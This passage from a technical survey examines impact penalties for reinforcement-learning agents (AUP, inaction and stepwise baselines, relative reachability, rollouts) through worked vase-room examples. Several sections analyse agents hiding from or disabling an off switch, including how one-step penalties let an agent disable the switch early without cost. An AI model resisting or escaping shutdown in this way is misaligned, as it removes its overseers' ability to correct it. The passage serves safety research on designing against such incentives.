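with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄ is the average of the possible true rewards, and E averages over them. Dividing by 1 − p gives attainable utility a weight of p/(1 − p), in the place where λ would stand. If the designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11. If they expect to do so after two steps, the weight is 1. A designer who expects to intervene soon should therefore want the agent to care more about keeping its options open.

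To make the formula look like AUP, Turner and colleagues also subtract the attainable utility the agent would have had if it had followed a fixed policy from the start, such as doing nothing. That term depends only on the time step, so it does not affect which policy is best. The formula rewards gains in attainable utility, whereas AUP penalises them. The derivation is a good argument for giving attainable utility some weight, but it does not justify AUP's comparison with ∅ or its use of the absolute value.

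The designer still has to choose a value for λ. Lindner and colleagues list the strength of the penalty, the baseline and the deviation measure as the three practical difficulties of impact measures. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues found that λ also affects how an agent learns. If the penalty is too large, the agent falls back on ∅ before it can adapt its policy. They therefore raised λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1 by default.

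### Why reaching the goal can be worth 1 − λ

In most of the 2019 experiments, the agent gets a primary reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, and the episode ends there. Once it has ended, the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues accordingly set Q*_i(s, a) to 0 for the action that reaches the goal, and then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |0 − Q*_i(s, ∅)| = SCALE(s)

The scaled penalty is exactly 1, so reaching the goal gives an R_AUP of 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, this is negative, and an agent that can get 0 by doing nothing will never finish the task. The result does not depend on the auxiliary rewards the designer drew or the layout of the grid, which makes λ easier to compare across environments. However, finishing is penalized as heavily as the worst possible loss, even though an episode may end only because the experimenter stopped it.

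The figure is exact only if the final action earns no auxiliary reward. Suppose state I had an exit that gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and the agent still collected its auxiliary rewards on the step it left. The auxiliary Q-values for the exit would be 1, 1 and 0, so the penalty would be 26.1 and the scaled penalty 0.93. The agent would stay if λ exceeded about 1.08. With γ close to 1 the discrepancy is usually small, because one step's reward is a small part of a long-run total.

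### Learning the penalised reward

An agent that learns by trial and error can keep a table of Q-values for R_AUP alongside its auxiliary tables and update them all at the same time. At first, the learning target for the R_AUP table keeps changing because its reward depends on auxiliary estimates that have not yet settled.

Turner and colleagues outline a proof that it settles down nonetheless. Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning, they assume that the agent's choices become greedy in the limit and that SCALE converges to a positive value in every state. The argument then has three steps:

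- **The penalty converges.** Each auxiliary table converges by Watkins and Dayan's theorem. Once every entry is within ε/(2N) of its true value, each of the N terms in PENALTY is off by at most ε/N, because it contains two entries. The sum is off by at most ε.
- **R_AUP converges.** It contains the ratio of two converging quantities, and the denominator stays away from zero.
- **The Q-values of R_AUP converge.** An error of δ in the reward on every step can change a discounted total by at most δ/(1 − γ). Once R_AUP is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its limit, the Q-values it implies are within ε/2 of the right ones, and further Q-learning brings the table within another ε/2 of those.

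The last step treats R_AUP as fixed once it is close to its limit, although it keeps changing slightly. This gap looks repairable because the changes shrink to zero. The experiments used a constant learning rate of 1, which violates the usual conditions, but this does no harm in their deterministic environments, where one trial of an action shows its exact consequences.

The theorem shows that an agent can learn the optimal policy for R_AUP, given unlimited experience and tables to store what it learns, but whether that policy avoids side effects depends on the auxiliary set and λ.

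### The 2020 form

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues use state-based auxiliary rewards, replace the sum with an average and drop SCALE:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, ∅)|

At I, the average penalty is 0.57 for "detour" and 6.3 for "break". Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards does not change this form of the penalty, but multiplying them all by 10 makes it ten times as large. The 2019 form is instead unaffected by scaling the rewards and changes when a constant is added.

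Values of λ from the two papers are therefore not comparable. In the one-step example, the agent switches to the detour at a λ of about 0.017 under the 2020 form, compared with 0.16 under the 2019 form. The 1 − λ result also no longer holds under the 2020 form, because the penalty for ending the episode is λ times the average attainable utility, which varies with the environment and the auxiliary rewards.

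### The value-difference family

Krakovna and colleagues compare two states instead of two actions. Their agent receives the task reward minus β · d(s; s′), where s is the state it has reached, s′ is the baseline state and β plays the part of λ. Leaving aside the rollouts they add for delayed effects, they write a whole family of deviation measures as

d(s; s′) = Σ w_x · f( V_x(s′) − V_x(s) )

Here x ranges over sources of value, V_x(s) is the value of state s according to x, w_x is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty term. For attainable utility, the sources are the N auxiliary rewards, each weight is 1/N, and f is the absolute value. For relative reachability, the sources are all the states, V_x(s) is the reachability of x from s, each weight is one over the number of states, and f keeps decreases and sets increases to zero.

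The designer can combine these choices. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the decreases in Q-values, compared with doing nothing for the last step. In the vase room, counting only decreases lowers the average penalty for "break" from 6.3 to 6, because the gain on R₃ is small. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest unequal weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care about reaching some states much more than others.

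With state-based rewards, deterministic transitions and the same one-step comparison, the attainable utility member of this family is the 2020 penalty without the factor γ. At I, it gives 0.63 for "detour" and 7 for "break". The two penalties differ when transitions are random. For the gamble that breaks the vase with probability 0.47, the 2020 penalty averages over the outcomes before comparing, which makes its R₃ term almost zero. Comparing the resulting states directly gives a difference of 1 if the vase breaks and 0.9 if it does not.

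### Nayebi's belief-based extension

An agent often cannot see the whole state. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to this case as part of a design for corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or shut them down. The agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state, and predicts the belief b′ it will have after acting. With k auxiliary utilities u_i that give each state a number between 0 and 1, the penalty is

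(1/k) · Σ |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|

where E_b averages over states S according to b.

Suppose we divide the attainable utilities in the vase room by 10 and use them as the u_i. If the agent is certain that it is in I, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.7. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it is already in B, the penalty is 0.56, because there may be no vase left to break. The u_i do not have to be attainable utilities. One of Nayebi's examples is a utility that is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it does not, which describes the present state and involves no maximisation over policies.

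The no-op also differs. In Nayebi's single-step game, the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The no-op appears only in the penalty calculation, not among these moves, and it leaves the state unchanged. In an MDP, however, the state can change during ∅. If a clock advances by itself, it also advances after ∅, so the AUP penalty does not count the change. Under Nayebi's definition, the agent would be penalized for that change if any u_i depended on the time.

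Nayebi also replaces the adjustable λ with a strict order of priorities. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, in which low impact comes fourth and the task last. If the task utility lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest penalty above zero, the weight on impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. No gain on the task can then outweigh even the smallest impact. With B = 1 and the penalty of 0.063 for the detour, the ratio would have to exceed about 32, and the agent would never cross the room by either route. The result is close to the outright ban that Krakovna and colleagues rejected. Nayebi's proof assumes that the agent always has some option with no impact.

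The table compares the variants at state I, where the agent is certain of its position and ∅ changes nothing.

| Form | What it compares | How it combines the differences | Weight | Detour | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Turner and colleagues | Q-values of an action and ∅ | Sum of absolute differences, divided by SCALE | λ | 0.061 | 0.673 |
| 2020, Turner and colleagues | Q-values of an action and ∅ | Average absolute difference | λ | 0.57 | 6.3 |
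| Attainable utility, Krakovna and colleagues | Optimal values of the actual and baseline states | Average absolute difference | β | 0.63 | 7 |
| Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues | Reachability of every state from the actual and baseline states | Average decrease | β | 0.063 | 0.63 |
| Belief-based, Nayebi | Expected utilities under the present and predicted beliefs | Average absolute difference | Fixed place in an order of priorities | 0.063 | 0.7 |

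Every form penalises "break" ten or eleven times as heavily as "detour" here, so a suitable weight would produce the same one-step choice under any of the first four. The forms differ when the agent moves. Walking back from J to I changes the auxiliary Q-values by the same total as walking out, 1.71, so the 2020 form penalises both trips equally. But SCALE is smaller in J, about 25.4, so the 2019 form gives the return trip a penalty of 0.067, compared with 0.061 for the trip out.

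## Why the comparison is made with doing nothing

The AUP penalty compares each action with ∅, but the formula would work with any other action as the reference. If "break" were the reference in the vase room, breaking the vase from state I would carry no penalty and doing nothing would carry a penalty of 18.9. The reference determines which behaviour goes unpenalized, so choosing ∅ needs an argument.

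### What the no-op is

Turner and colleagues assume that ∅ exists. They could hardly derive it, because an MDP specifies actions and their consequences without marking any action as inactive. In J, "detour", "break" and ∅ all leave the agent where it is and differ only in their labels. Krakovna and colleagues give ∅ some meaning by treating it as switching the agent off for one step while the rest of the world carries on.

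Work on other kinds of agent also has to specify what an action is compared with. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about pricing the risks of agents that make payments or deploy code. It defines an action as having side effects if the action changes what is likely to happen to certain external records, compared with a null action or whatever no-op the contract names, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm relative to a reference action, which the designer either fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy.

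In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) used a different kind of inaction as the baseline, a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), credits them with introducing the comparison with inaction. They imagine that the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X the event that it does not. The AI's impact is then the difference between the probabilities of future worlds given X and given ¬X. The gas makes ¬X possible, since probabilities conditional on an impossible event would make no sense. X can still be almost certain, as the designers presumably want to use the AI they have built.

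This baseline differs from a series of no-ops because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an AI can affect the world merely by being there. People may behave differently around a running system even if it always chooses ∅. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active. The box is meant to ensure that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions, not to contain the AI. They concede that if the signal failed, people would probably try again.

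The no-op also lasts for only one step, whereas an AI that was never turned on does nothing at any point.

### Comparing with the present

A more obvious way to measure change is to compare attainable utility before and after the action, for example by comparing V*_i(s), the agent's attainable utility at the moment it acts, with Q*_i(s, a). In the vase room, V*_R₃(I) = 9 but Q*_R₃(I, ∅) = 8.1, so an agent that did nothing would incur a penalty of 0.9. The agent attains 9 by breaking the vase at once, and waiting a step reduces this by a tenth.

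"Break" has a Q-value of 9 under R₃, so it would incur no penalty. If R₃ were the only auxiliary reward, an agent with no task would break the vase to avoid the penalty for waiting. In general, V*_i(s) − Q*_i(s, a) is zero only when a is an optimal first action for R_i, so this penalty would give the agent an unwanted incentive to pursue the auxiliary rewards. Comparing with Q*_i(s, ∅) avoids this because in both cases the agent takes one step before it starts to pursue R_i.

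The designer could instead compare the optimal values of the states before and after the action. Doing nothing then carries no penalty as long as the world doesn't change. But if the world changes by itself, this comparison penalizes the agent for those changes, as with the advancing clock under Nayebi's definition.

Comparing with the current state would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. The agent is on now and could stay on, so allowing a shutdown would count as a large loss of attainable utility. In a comment on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), TurnTrout says he likes this comparison but that it leads to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives".

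### Three baselines as branching timelines

The agent's actual history is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to the present state s_t. Each of the three baselines in the literature is a different state to compare with s_t.

- **Starting-state baseline.** There is no second line. The comparison is always with s₀, however long ago that was.
- **Inaction baseline.** A second line branches off at s₀, and along it the agent chooses ∅ at every step. The comparison is between the ends of the two lines after t steps. They can drift further and further apart.
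- **Stepwise inaction baseline.** The second line branches off at s_{t−1} and is one step long. The agent chooses ∅ on that step instead of its actual last action. At the next step a new branch starts from s_t, and the old one no longer matters.

Krakovna and colleagues test the starting-state baseline with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once someone has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. With the starting-state baseline, a penalty on lost options therefore gives the agent a reason to take away the person's meal, which is a form of interference.

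The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, because the person would also eat it if the agent did nothing. However, it creates a different problem. In another example, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty on every step that the vase stays intact. To avoid further penalties, the agent can put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which is called offsetting.

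With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase. On the next step, the comparison with doing nothing starts with the vase already rescued, so putting it back in danger would not cancel any of the earlier penalty.

A small change to the vase room shows both problems. Suppose the vase is about to break by itself, so that every action in I except "detour" now leads to B. Taking the detour saves the vase while the agent stays in J, but if the agent returns to I, the vase is again about to break. The optimal values for R₁ and R₃ remain the same, but an agent pursuing R₂, which gives reward only in I, now does best by alternating between I and J. The optimal value for R₂ is about 5.26 in I, 4.74 in J and 0 in B.

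The table gives the total penalty for three courses of action, all starting in I. The penalty at each step is the sum of the absolute differences between the three optimal values in the actual state and those in the baseline state. The total discounts later steps by 0.9, as usual, and uses no weight or scaling.

| Baseline | Do nothing, so the vase breaks | Save the vase and stay in J | Save the vase, go back and let it break |
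|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 162.6 | 14.3 | 133.2 |
| Inaction | 0 | 166.4 | 31.3 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 16.6 | 17.9 |

Suppose the vase is about to break because its owner wants the pieces for a mosaic. The agent should leave it alone, but the starting-state baseline penalizes this far more than any other course. Now suppose the vase is slipping off its stand, and the agent gets a one-off reward for catching it. (Strictly, the state would have to record whether the agent has already received the reward.) The inaction baseline penalizes catching the vase and keeping it safe more than five times as heavily as catching it and then letting it break.

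Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing carries no penalty, and letting the vase break after saving it carries a slightly larger penalty than keeping it safe. The transitions are identical whether or not the owner wanted the vase broken, so the penalty for saving it is the same in both cases, and any difference has to come from the task reward.

The stepwise baseline also has a practical advantage, described in Krakovna's post. It depends only on the previous state, whereas the inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. AUP can therefore use an ordinary reward function R_AUP(s, a), without including the time step in the state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still uses the stepwise baseline, for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues. However, because this baseline ignores earlier states,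 it causes problems with delayed effects and with actions that the agent ought to undo.

### What counts as the agent's doing

Both inaction baselines use the no-op action ∅ to separate what the agent does from what would happen anyway. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna explains that the agent counts as the cause of any difference from the world where it does nothing. According to the post, the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen.

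A commenter on the post wondered whether an impact measure could treat bad default outcomes differently, since letting someone die seems different from letting someone live. Vika replied that if someone dies while an agent is not deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. TurnTrout asked how anyone would know what should happen. On this view, an impact penalty never requires an agent to help, so if helping matters, the task reward has to include it.

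This test for causation has a familiar weakness. In the room where the vase is about to break, "break" and ∅ both lead from I to B, so smashing the vase incurs no penalty. The agent made no difference to the outcome, but most people would say it broke the vase.

There is more than one way to define the world without the agent's action. Armstrong and Levinstein condition on the AI being off, which can bring in other differences. If an AI usually fails to start because of a power cut, most worlds in which it is off are also dark, and the comparison would count the lights being on as part of its impact. Their setup relies on a random failure in a gas, which has no such associations, so it should come close to a causal comparison. They mention in a footnote that a causal version might be preferable, but use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual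 Actuarial Runtime* uses the causal version, in which do(a) means intervening to set the action to a, as opposed to observing that the agent took it. In an MDP, T(s, ∅) already gives the consequences of choosing ∅, so this problem does not arise.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) also distinguishes between alternatives in the past and in the future. An agent using the inaction baseline has to work out what would have happened if it had done nothing since it was first switched on. An agent choosing its next action only has to predict what would follow from each option, which is usually easier because errors have less time to build up.

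### How the world came to be in good order

Penalizing change makes sense only if something is worth preserving. Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline is based on a different assumption about what that is.

The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent began. This is reasonable for a tidy room but not for a sushi restaurant, where the food is meant to be eaten. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will lead to good results if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes also adapt to what the agent has done. If a robot moves a chair, people may rearrange the rest of the furniture around it, and the agent should then avoid disturbing the new arrangement.

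Naiff and Goel give a good reason to prefer this last assumption for long periods. People may have made decisions that rely on a change the agent made long ago, so reversing it could do serious harm. An inaction baseline doesn't account for those decisions, because the change never happened in the timeline it uses for comparison.

Over time, it may become hard to determine what the world would be like without the agent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares a person who takes advice from an AI system with the same person acting without it. Researchers could in principle observe the unassisted person when the system is first deployed, but skills fade with disuse. A person who has relied on the system for years may do worse on a day without it than if they had never used it. An inaction baseline would compare them with how they would be if they had never used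 the system, while a stepwise baseline would compare them with how they would manage without it today. The paper keeps the original baseline fixed and leaves the drift in unassisted performance to future work.

### Why gains count as well as losses

After choosing the baseline, the designer still has to decide whether to penalise increases in attainable utility. Turner and colleagues argue for doing so because designers must remain able to correct the agent, even though they do not mind if it becomes better able to pursue the correct reward.

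Suppose the agent is in state I of the original vase room and people will switch it off on the next step unless it hides. Once off, it gets no more reward. If it chooses ∅, its Q-values for the three auxiliary rewards are 1, 1 and 0, because it gets only the current step's reward. If hiding permanently prevents the shutdown and leaves the agent in I, the Q-values for hiding are 10, 10 and 8.1. Hiding therefore raises all three, by a total of 26.1. A penalty on decreases alone would be zero and would not discourage hiding, while a penalty on absolute changes is 26.1. SCALE is only 2 here, so the scaled penalty is about 13, and at the default λ of 0.67 hiding reduces the agent's reward by about 8.7.

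Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies to losses as well as gains. If ∅ would leave the agent running, switching itself off is a loss of 26.1. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but does not seek it, and in this example both resisting a shutdown and causing one are penalized. The example depends on the shutdown coming on the next step, since a one-step comparison largely misses a later one.

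The drawback is that the penalty also applies to improvements. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalising only decreases does. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. The system ought to use the discovery, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

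The penalty is small if the agent could make the same improvement one step later, as with the R₃ gain from breaking the vase, and much larger if the opportunity is about to disappear. In the room where the vase is slipping off its stand, saving it raises the optimal value of R₁ by 10 and that of R₂ by 4.7, and lowers that of R₃ by 1.9, compared with letting it break. The absolute changes add up to 16.6, of which only 1.9 comes from a decrease.

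Catching a falling vase and hiding from a shutdown both prevent something that ∅ would allow. A designer who drops the penalty on gains to encourage catching the vase also lowers the penalty for hiding from a shutdown, and for blocking the owner who wants a mosaic. A decrease-only penalty gives the agent no particular reason to interfere with the owner, but does little to deter it if interfering is convenient.

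### A formal definition of interference

The sushi restaurant illustrates interference but does not define it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, supply a definition. They use a bonus for keeping options open where AUP uses a penalty for changing them. Each possible future task i consists of reaching a goal state, and F(i) is the probability that it will be the agent's next task. In any state s that does not end the episode, the agent receives the bonus

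r_aux(s) = β(1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · V*_i(s)

where V*_i(s) is the reachability of the goal from s, which is γᴺ if the journey takes N steps.

Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always choosing ∅. Interference means departing from π′ for some purpose other than the current task. To detect it, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the bonus is left. Let W_π(s₀) be the expected discounted total of the bonus for an agent that follows policy π from the starting state. There is an interference incentive if, for some policy π,

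W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with nothing to do could then still gain by departing from the default.

Their example has two states, x₀ and x₁, and the agent starts in x₀. Action a takes it to x₁, from which it can never return, and action b keeps it in x₀. The baseline policy always chooses a. x₀ could be the world with the sushi and x₁ the world after someone has eaten it. Task 0 is to reach x₀ and task 1 is to reach x₁.

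In x₁, the agent has already completed task 1, and task 0 is impossible. Leaving out the common factor β(1 − γ), the bonus per step is F(1). In x₀, the agent has completed task 0 and could complete task 1 one step later, so the bonus is F(0) + γF(1). Staying in x₀ is therefore better than following the baseline if F(0) + γF(1) > F(1), or

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.9, the agent has an incentive to interfere unless task 1 is at least ten times as likely as task 0. If the two are equally likely, the bonus is 0.95 per step in x₀ and 0.5 in x₁. The bonus is higher in x₀ because staying there only delays task 1, whereas moving to x₁ permanently rules out task 0.

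To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduce an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the real agent has acted. Both agents then pursue the goal of the future task. The first to arrive waits for the other, and the bonus counts only once both have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth γ^max(n, n′). The real agent therefore gets no credit for being able to reach a goal that the reference agent can't, and no extra credit for being able to reach one sooner.

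This works because W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀) for every policy π, where π′ is the baseline policy. The larger of n and n′ is at least n′, so γ^max(n, n′) is at most γ^n′ for every task at every time step. Summing these terms over all tasks and time steps shows that no policy can earn more than the total of the γ^n′ terms. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly that total.

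In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ from the first step on and can never complete task 0. Staying in x₀ then gives a bonus of γF(1) per step, less than the F(1) the agent would get by following the baseline.

The argument fails when chance is involved, because random events may turn out differently for the real agent and the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. A future task may need the vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in each agent's world. If the two outcomes are independent, it survives in both worlds with probability 0.81. The agent can raise this to 0.9 by stopping the person, so it again has a reason to interfere.

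The designers want the agent to leave the person alone in the 10% of cases where the vase is about to fall, and not to break the vase in the other 90%. The comparison should therefore expose both agents to the same chance events. In a simulation, this means giving both the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates those events. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

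AUP satisfies the definition of having no interference incentive almost by construction, even when chance is involved. Its penalty is never negative and is always zero for ∅, so with no task reward, no policy can beat doing nothing. But chance can still make the penalty the wrong size. Suppose the agent is in I of the original vase room, and on this step only, a person has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase. Under R₁, Q*(I, ∅) is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, and "break" has a Q-value of 1 as before. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 8.1, whether or not the person was about to knock it over anyway. If "break" and ∅ were compared under the same random outcome, the penalty would be 9 when the vase would have survived and zero otherwise.

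### Measuring impact and judging performance

Inaction can also serve as a standard for how well an agent has done. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the baseline value V^∅ as the expected return, under the designer's true reward, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that achieves less than V^∅ has made things worse. The paper represents the agent's absence by separate transition probabilities rather than by one of the agent's actions, so its baseline is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's than to the no-op.

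A robot that knocks over a vase may fall below V^∅ without causing a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point. The orthogonal value V^⊥ is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. (Formally, it comes from the distribution with the shortest description as a computer program.) A performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

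V ≤ η · V^⊥ + (1 − η) · V^∅

In the 48 by 48 grid example, V^∅ is about 7.8 and V^⊥ is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the world's good starting state, and about 3.7 from the improvements people later make. The starting-state baseline relies only on the value of the starting state, while the inaction baseline also relies on the value of the improvements.

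Marklund and colleagues note that research on side effects uses inaction to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to evaluate performance. These two uses can give very different results for the same action. In the original vase room, breaking the vase from I has an unscaled AUP penalty of 18.9, whatever the true reward is. Compared with doing nothing for ever, however, the agent has done harm if the true reward is R₁, where breaking the vase is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 10, and has done well if it is R₃, where the values are 9 and 0. The 0 differs from Q*_R₃(I, ∅) = 8.1 because Q* is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally.

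An agent can compute the AUP penalty without knowing the true reward, but computing V^∅ requires either the true reward or a probability distribution over possible rewards. Marklund and colleagues use a distribution that represents the designer's uncertainty.

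## Effects that unfold over several steps

The stepwise baseline does best in the sushi restaurant and on the conveyor belt, but researchers built both cases by hand to expose particular faults. One such case is enough to refute a general claim about a baseline, but it cannot show how often the fault would appear in environments that were not designed to contain it. The cases against the stepwise baseline have the same limits, and most of them involve delayed effects.

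### An off switch with two steps' notice

*Conservative Agency* gives an example in which an agent will shut down for good unless it disables an off switch within the first two time steps. The only auxiliary reward, R_on, is 1 on every step that the agent is still on. If the agent disables the switch at step one, it can collect this reward forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's default γ of 0.996. The paper gives the value of waiting a step as γ/(1 − γ), or 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. The penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down, where R_on is worth nothing.

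Even the penalty of 1 looks too high. The agent is on during step one whether it waits or not, so it collects that step's reward in both cases. If it waits, it can still disable the switch at step two. Hence

Q*_on(s₁, ∅) = 1 + γ · 1/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ)

This is 250 again, so the penalty is 0. The paper's figure would be right if the agent earned nothing while it waited. At step two, waiting leads to shutdown and is worth 1, while disabling the switch is still worth 250, so the penalty is 249. The agent can avoid this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier.

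Q*(s, ∅) includes only one idle step. An agent that pursued R_on perfectly would disable the switch at step two, so the baseline already includes the act the penalty was meant to deter.

The same assumption can hide damage. Suppose R₁, the intact-vase reward, is the only auxiliary reward, and the agent in the vase room bumps the vase, which will topple and break unless the agent steadies it on the next step. An agent maximizing R₁ would steady it, so the attainable utility of R₁ is still 10 and the bump carries no penalty. On the next step, the vase would also break if the agent did nothing, so the agent can walk away and let it break without penalty.

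Delay alone does not make a one-step AUP comparison go wrong, because optimal values already take the future into account. If a vase will hit the floor after three more steps and the agent can't catch it, the attainable utility of R₁ drops at once from 10 to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem of delay with a vase dropped from a high-rise building, where a broken vase is the default outcome by the time it hits the ground. This is a fair objection to comparing only current states. A one-step AUP comparison goes wrong when the agent could still prevent the effect, as with the toppling vase, or could still bring it about, as with the switch.

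### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is to let the idleness last longer. An agent with a model of its environment can simulate two futures from its present state:

- In one, it takes the action a and then chooses ∅ for k steps.
- In the other, it chooses ∅ instead of a and then chooses ∅ for the same k steps.

It then works out the optimal value of each auxiliary reward in both futures and adds up the absolute differences. The agent is still assumed to pursue each reward perfectly, but only from the end of the rollout, when it may be too late to intervene. In the off-switch example, the agent is still on in the first future and off in the second, so the penalty for disabling the switch is the full 250. For the toppling vase, R₁ is worth 0 in the first future and 10 in the second, so the penalty for the bump is 10.

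Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulate no-ops until time step 9 and compare the values at that one time. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses anything that happens later. They prefer to compare a weighted sum over all later times, which they call the rollout value:

RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) · { V*_i(s) + γ V*_i(s⁽¹⁾) + γ² V*_i(s⁽²⁾) + … }

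Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k idle steps from s. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so if a state never changes, its rollout value equals its optimal value.

Suppose the bumped vase wobbles for several idle steps before it breaks, and the agent could save it at any time before then. The table gives the penalty for the bump under R₁, with γ = 0.9.

| Idle steps before the vase breaks | No rollout | Comparison after nine idle steps | Discounted sum |
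|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

The single comparison gives either the whole penalty or none. The discounted sum always penalizes the breakage, but the penalty is small if the delay is long. It also penalizes temporary harm, such as blocking a road that reopens before the ninth step.

Turner and colleagues report that rollout length made little difference to their results, as long as the rollout was long enough to include the relevant interaction with the environment. This is easy to ensure in a small grid, where the designer knows when the interaction will happen. In a less familiar environment, it would be hard to know how long the rollout needs to be, which is a good reason to prefer the sum.

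The sum has infinitely many terms, but in a deterministic environment the agent does not have to add them one by one. If n(s) is the state that ∅ leads to from s, then

RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) · V*_i(s) + γ · RV_i(n(s))

This resembles the Bellman equation without the maximum, because the agent has no choices to make during a rollout. The formula printed in the paper also multiplies the last term by 1 − γ, which does not match the sum. In a room where nothing changes, with γ = 0.9, the printed version would reduce every value to about 11% of its correct value.

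The formula assumes that ∅ has a single outcome. If the outcome is random, the natural extension is to average RV_i over the possible next states. But averaging before comparing can again let opposite changes in value cancel, as they nearly did for R₃ on the risky path through the vase room.

Lindner and colleagues make the more basic objection that an inaction rollout lets the agent take its current action and nothing afterwards. A robot considering a jump can't control its landing in the simulation, so the penalty includes a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating some other policy after the action, such as the one the agent is currently following. This would remove the fall, but the penalty would then depend on the policy, which depends on the penalty.

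### The open door

Rollouts also leave unsolved a problem that Krakovna and colleagues describe in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

R₁ is again the only auxiliary reward, worth 10 if the vase is intact or can still be saved, and 0 once it is broken. In the rollout for opening the door, the agent leaves the door open and the vase breaks. In the baseline rollout, the agent stays at home and the vase survives. The penalty for opening the door is therefore 10, and the agent opens it if the shopping is worth more than that.

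The agent is now outside with the door open. The stepwise baseline restarts from this state, where the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Walking on to the shop has the same result, so it carries no further penalty. The agent has already been penalized for the broken vase, and saving the vase would not reverse that penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to close the door. AUP does worse, because it penalises the agent for closing it. Closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise break, which raises the attainable utility of R₁ from 0 to 10, and AUP penalises increases as well as decreases.

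| Comparison | Opening the door | Then walking on | Then closing the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, decreases only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 10 on every later step | 0 |

An AUP agent incurs a total penalty of 20 if it closes the door and 10 if it leaves it open. Without rollouts, AUP would still penalize closing the door but would not penalize opening it. A car that has accelerated towards a red light is in a similar position, because continuing is now the default and braking counts as the change.

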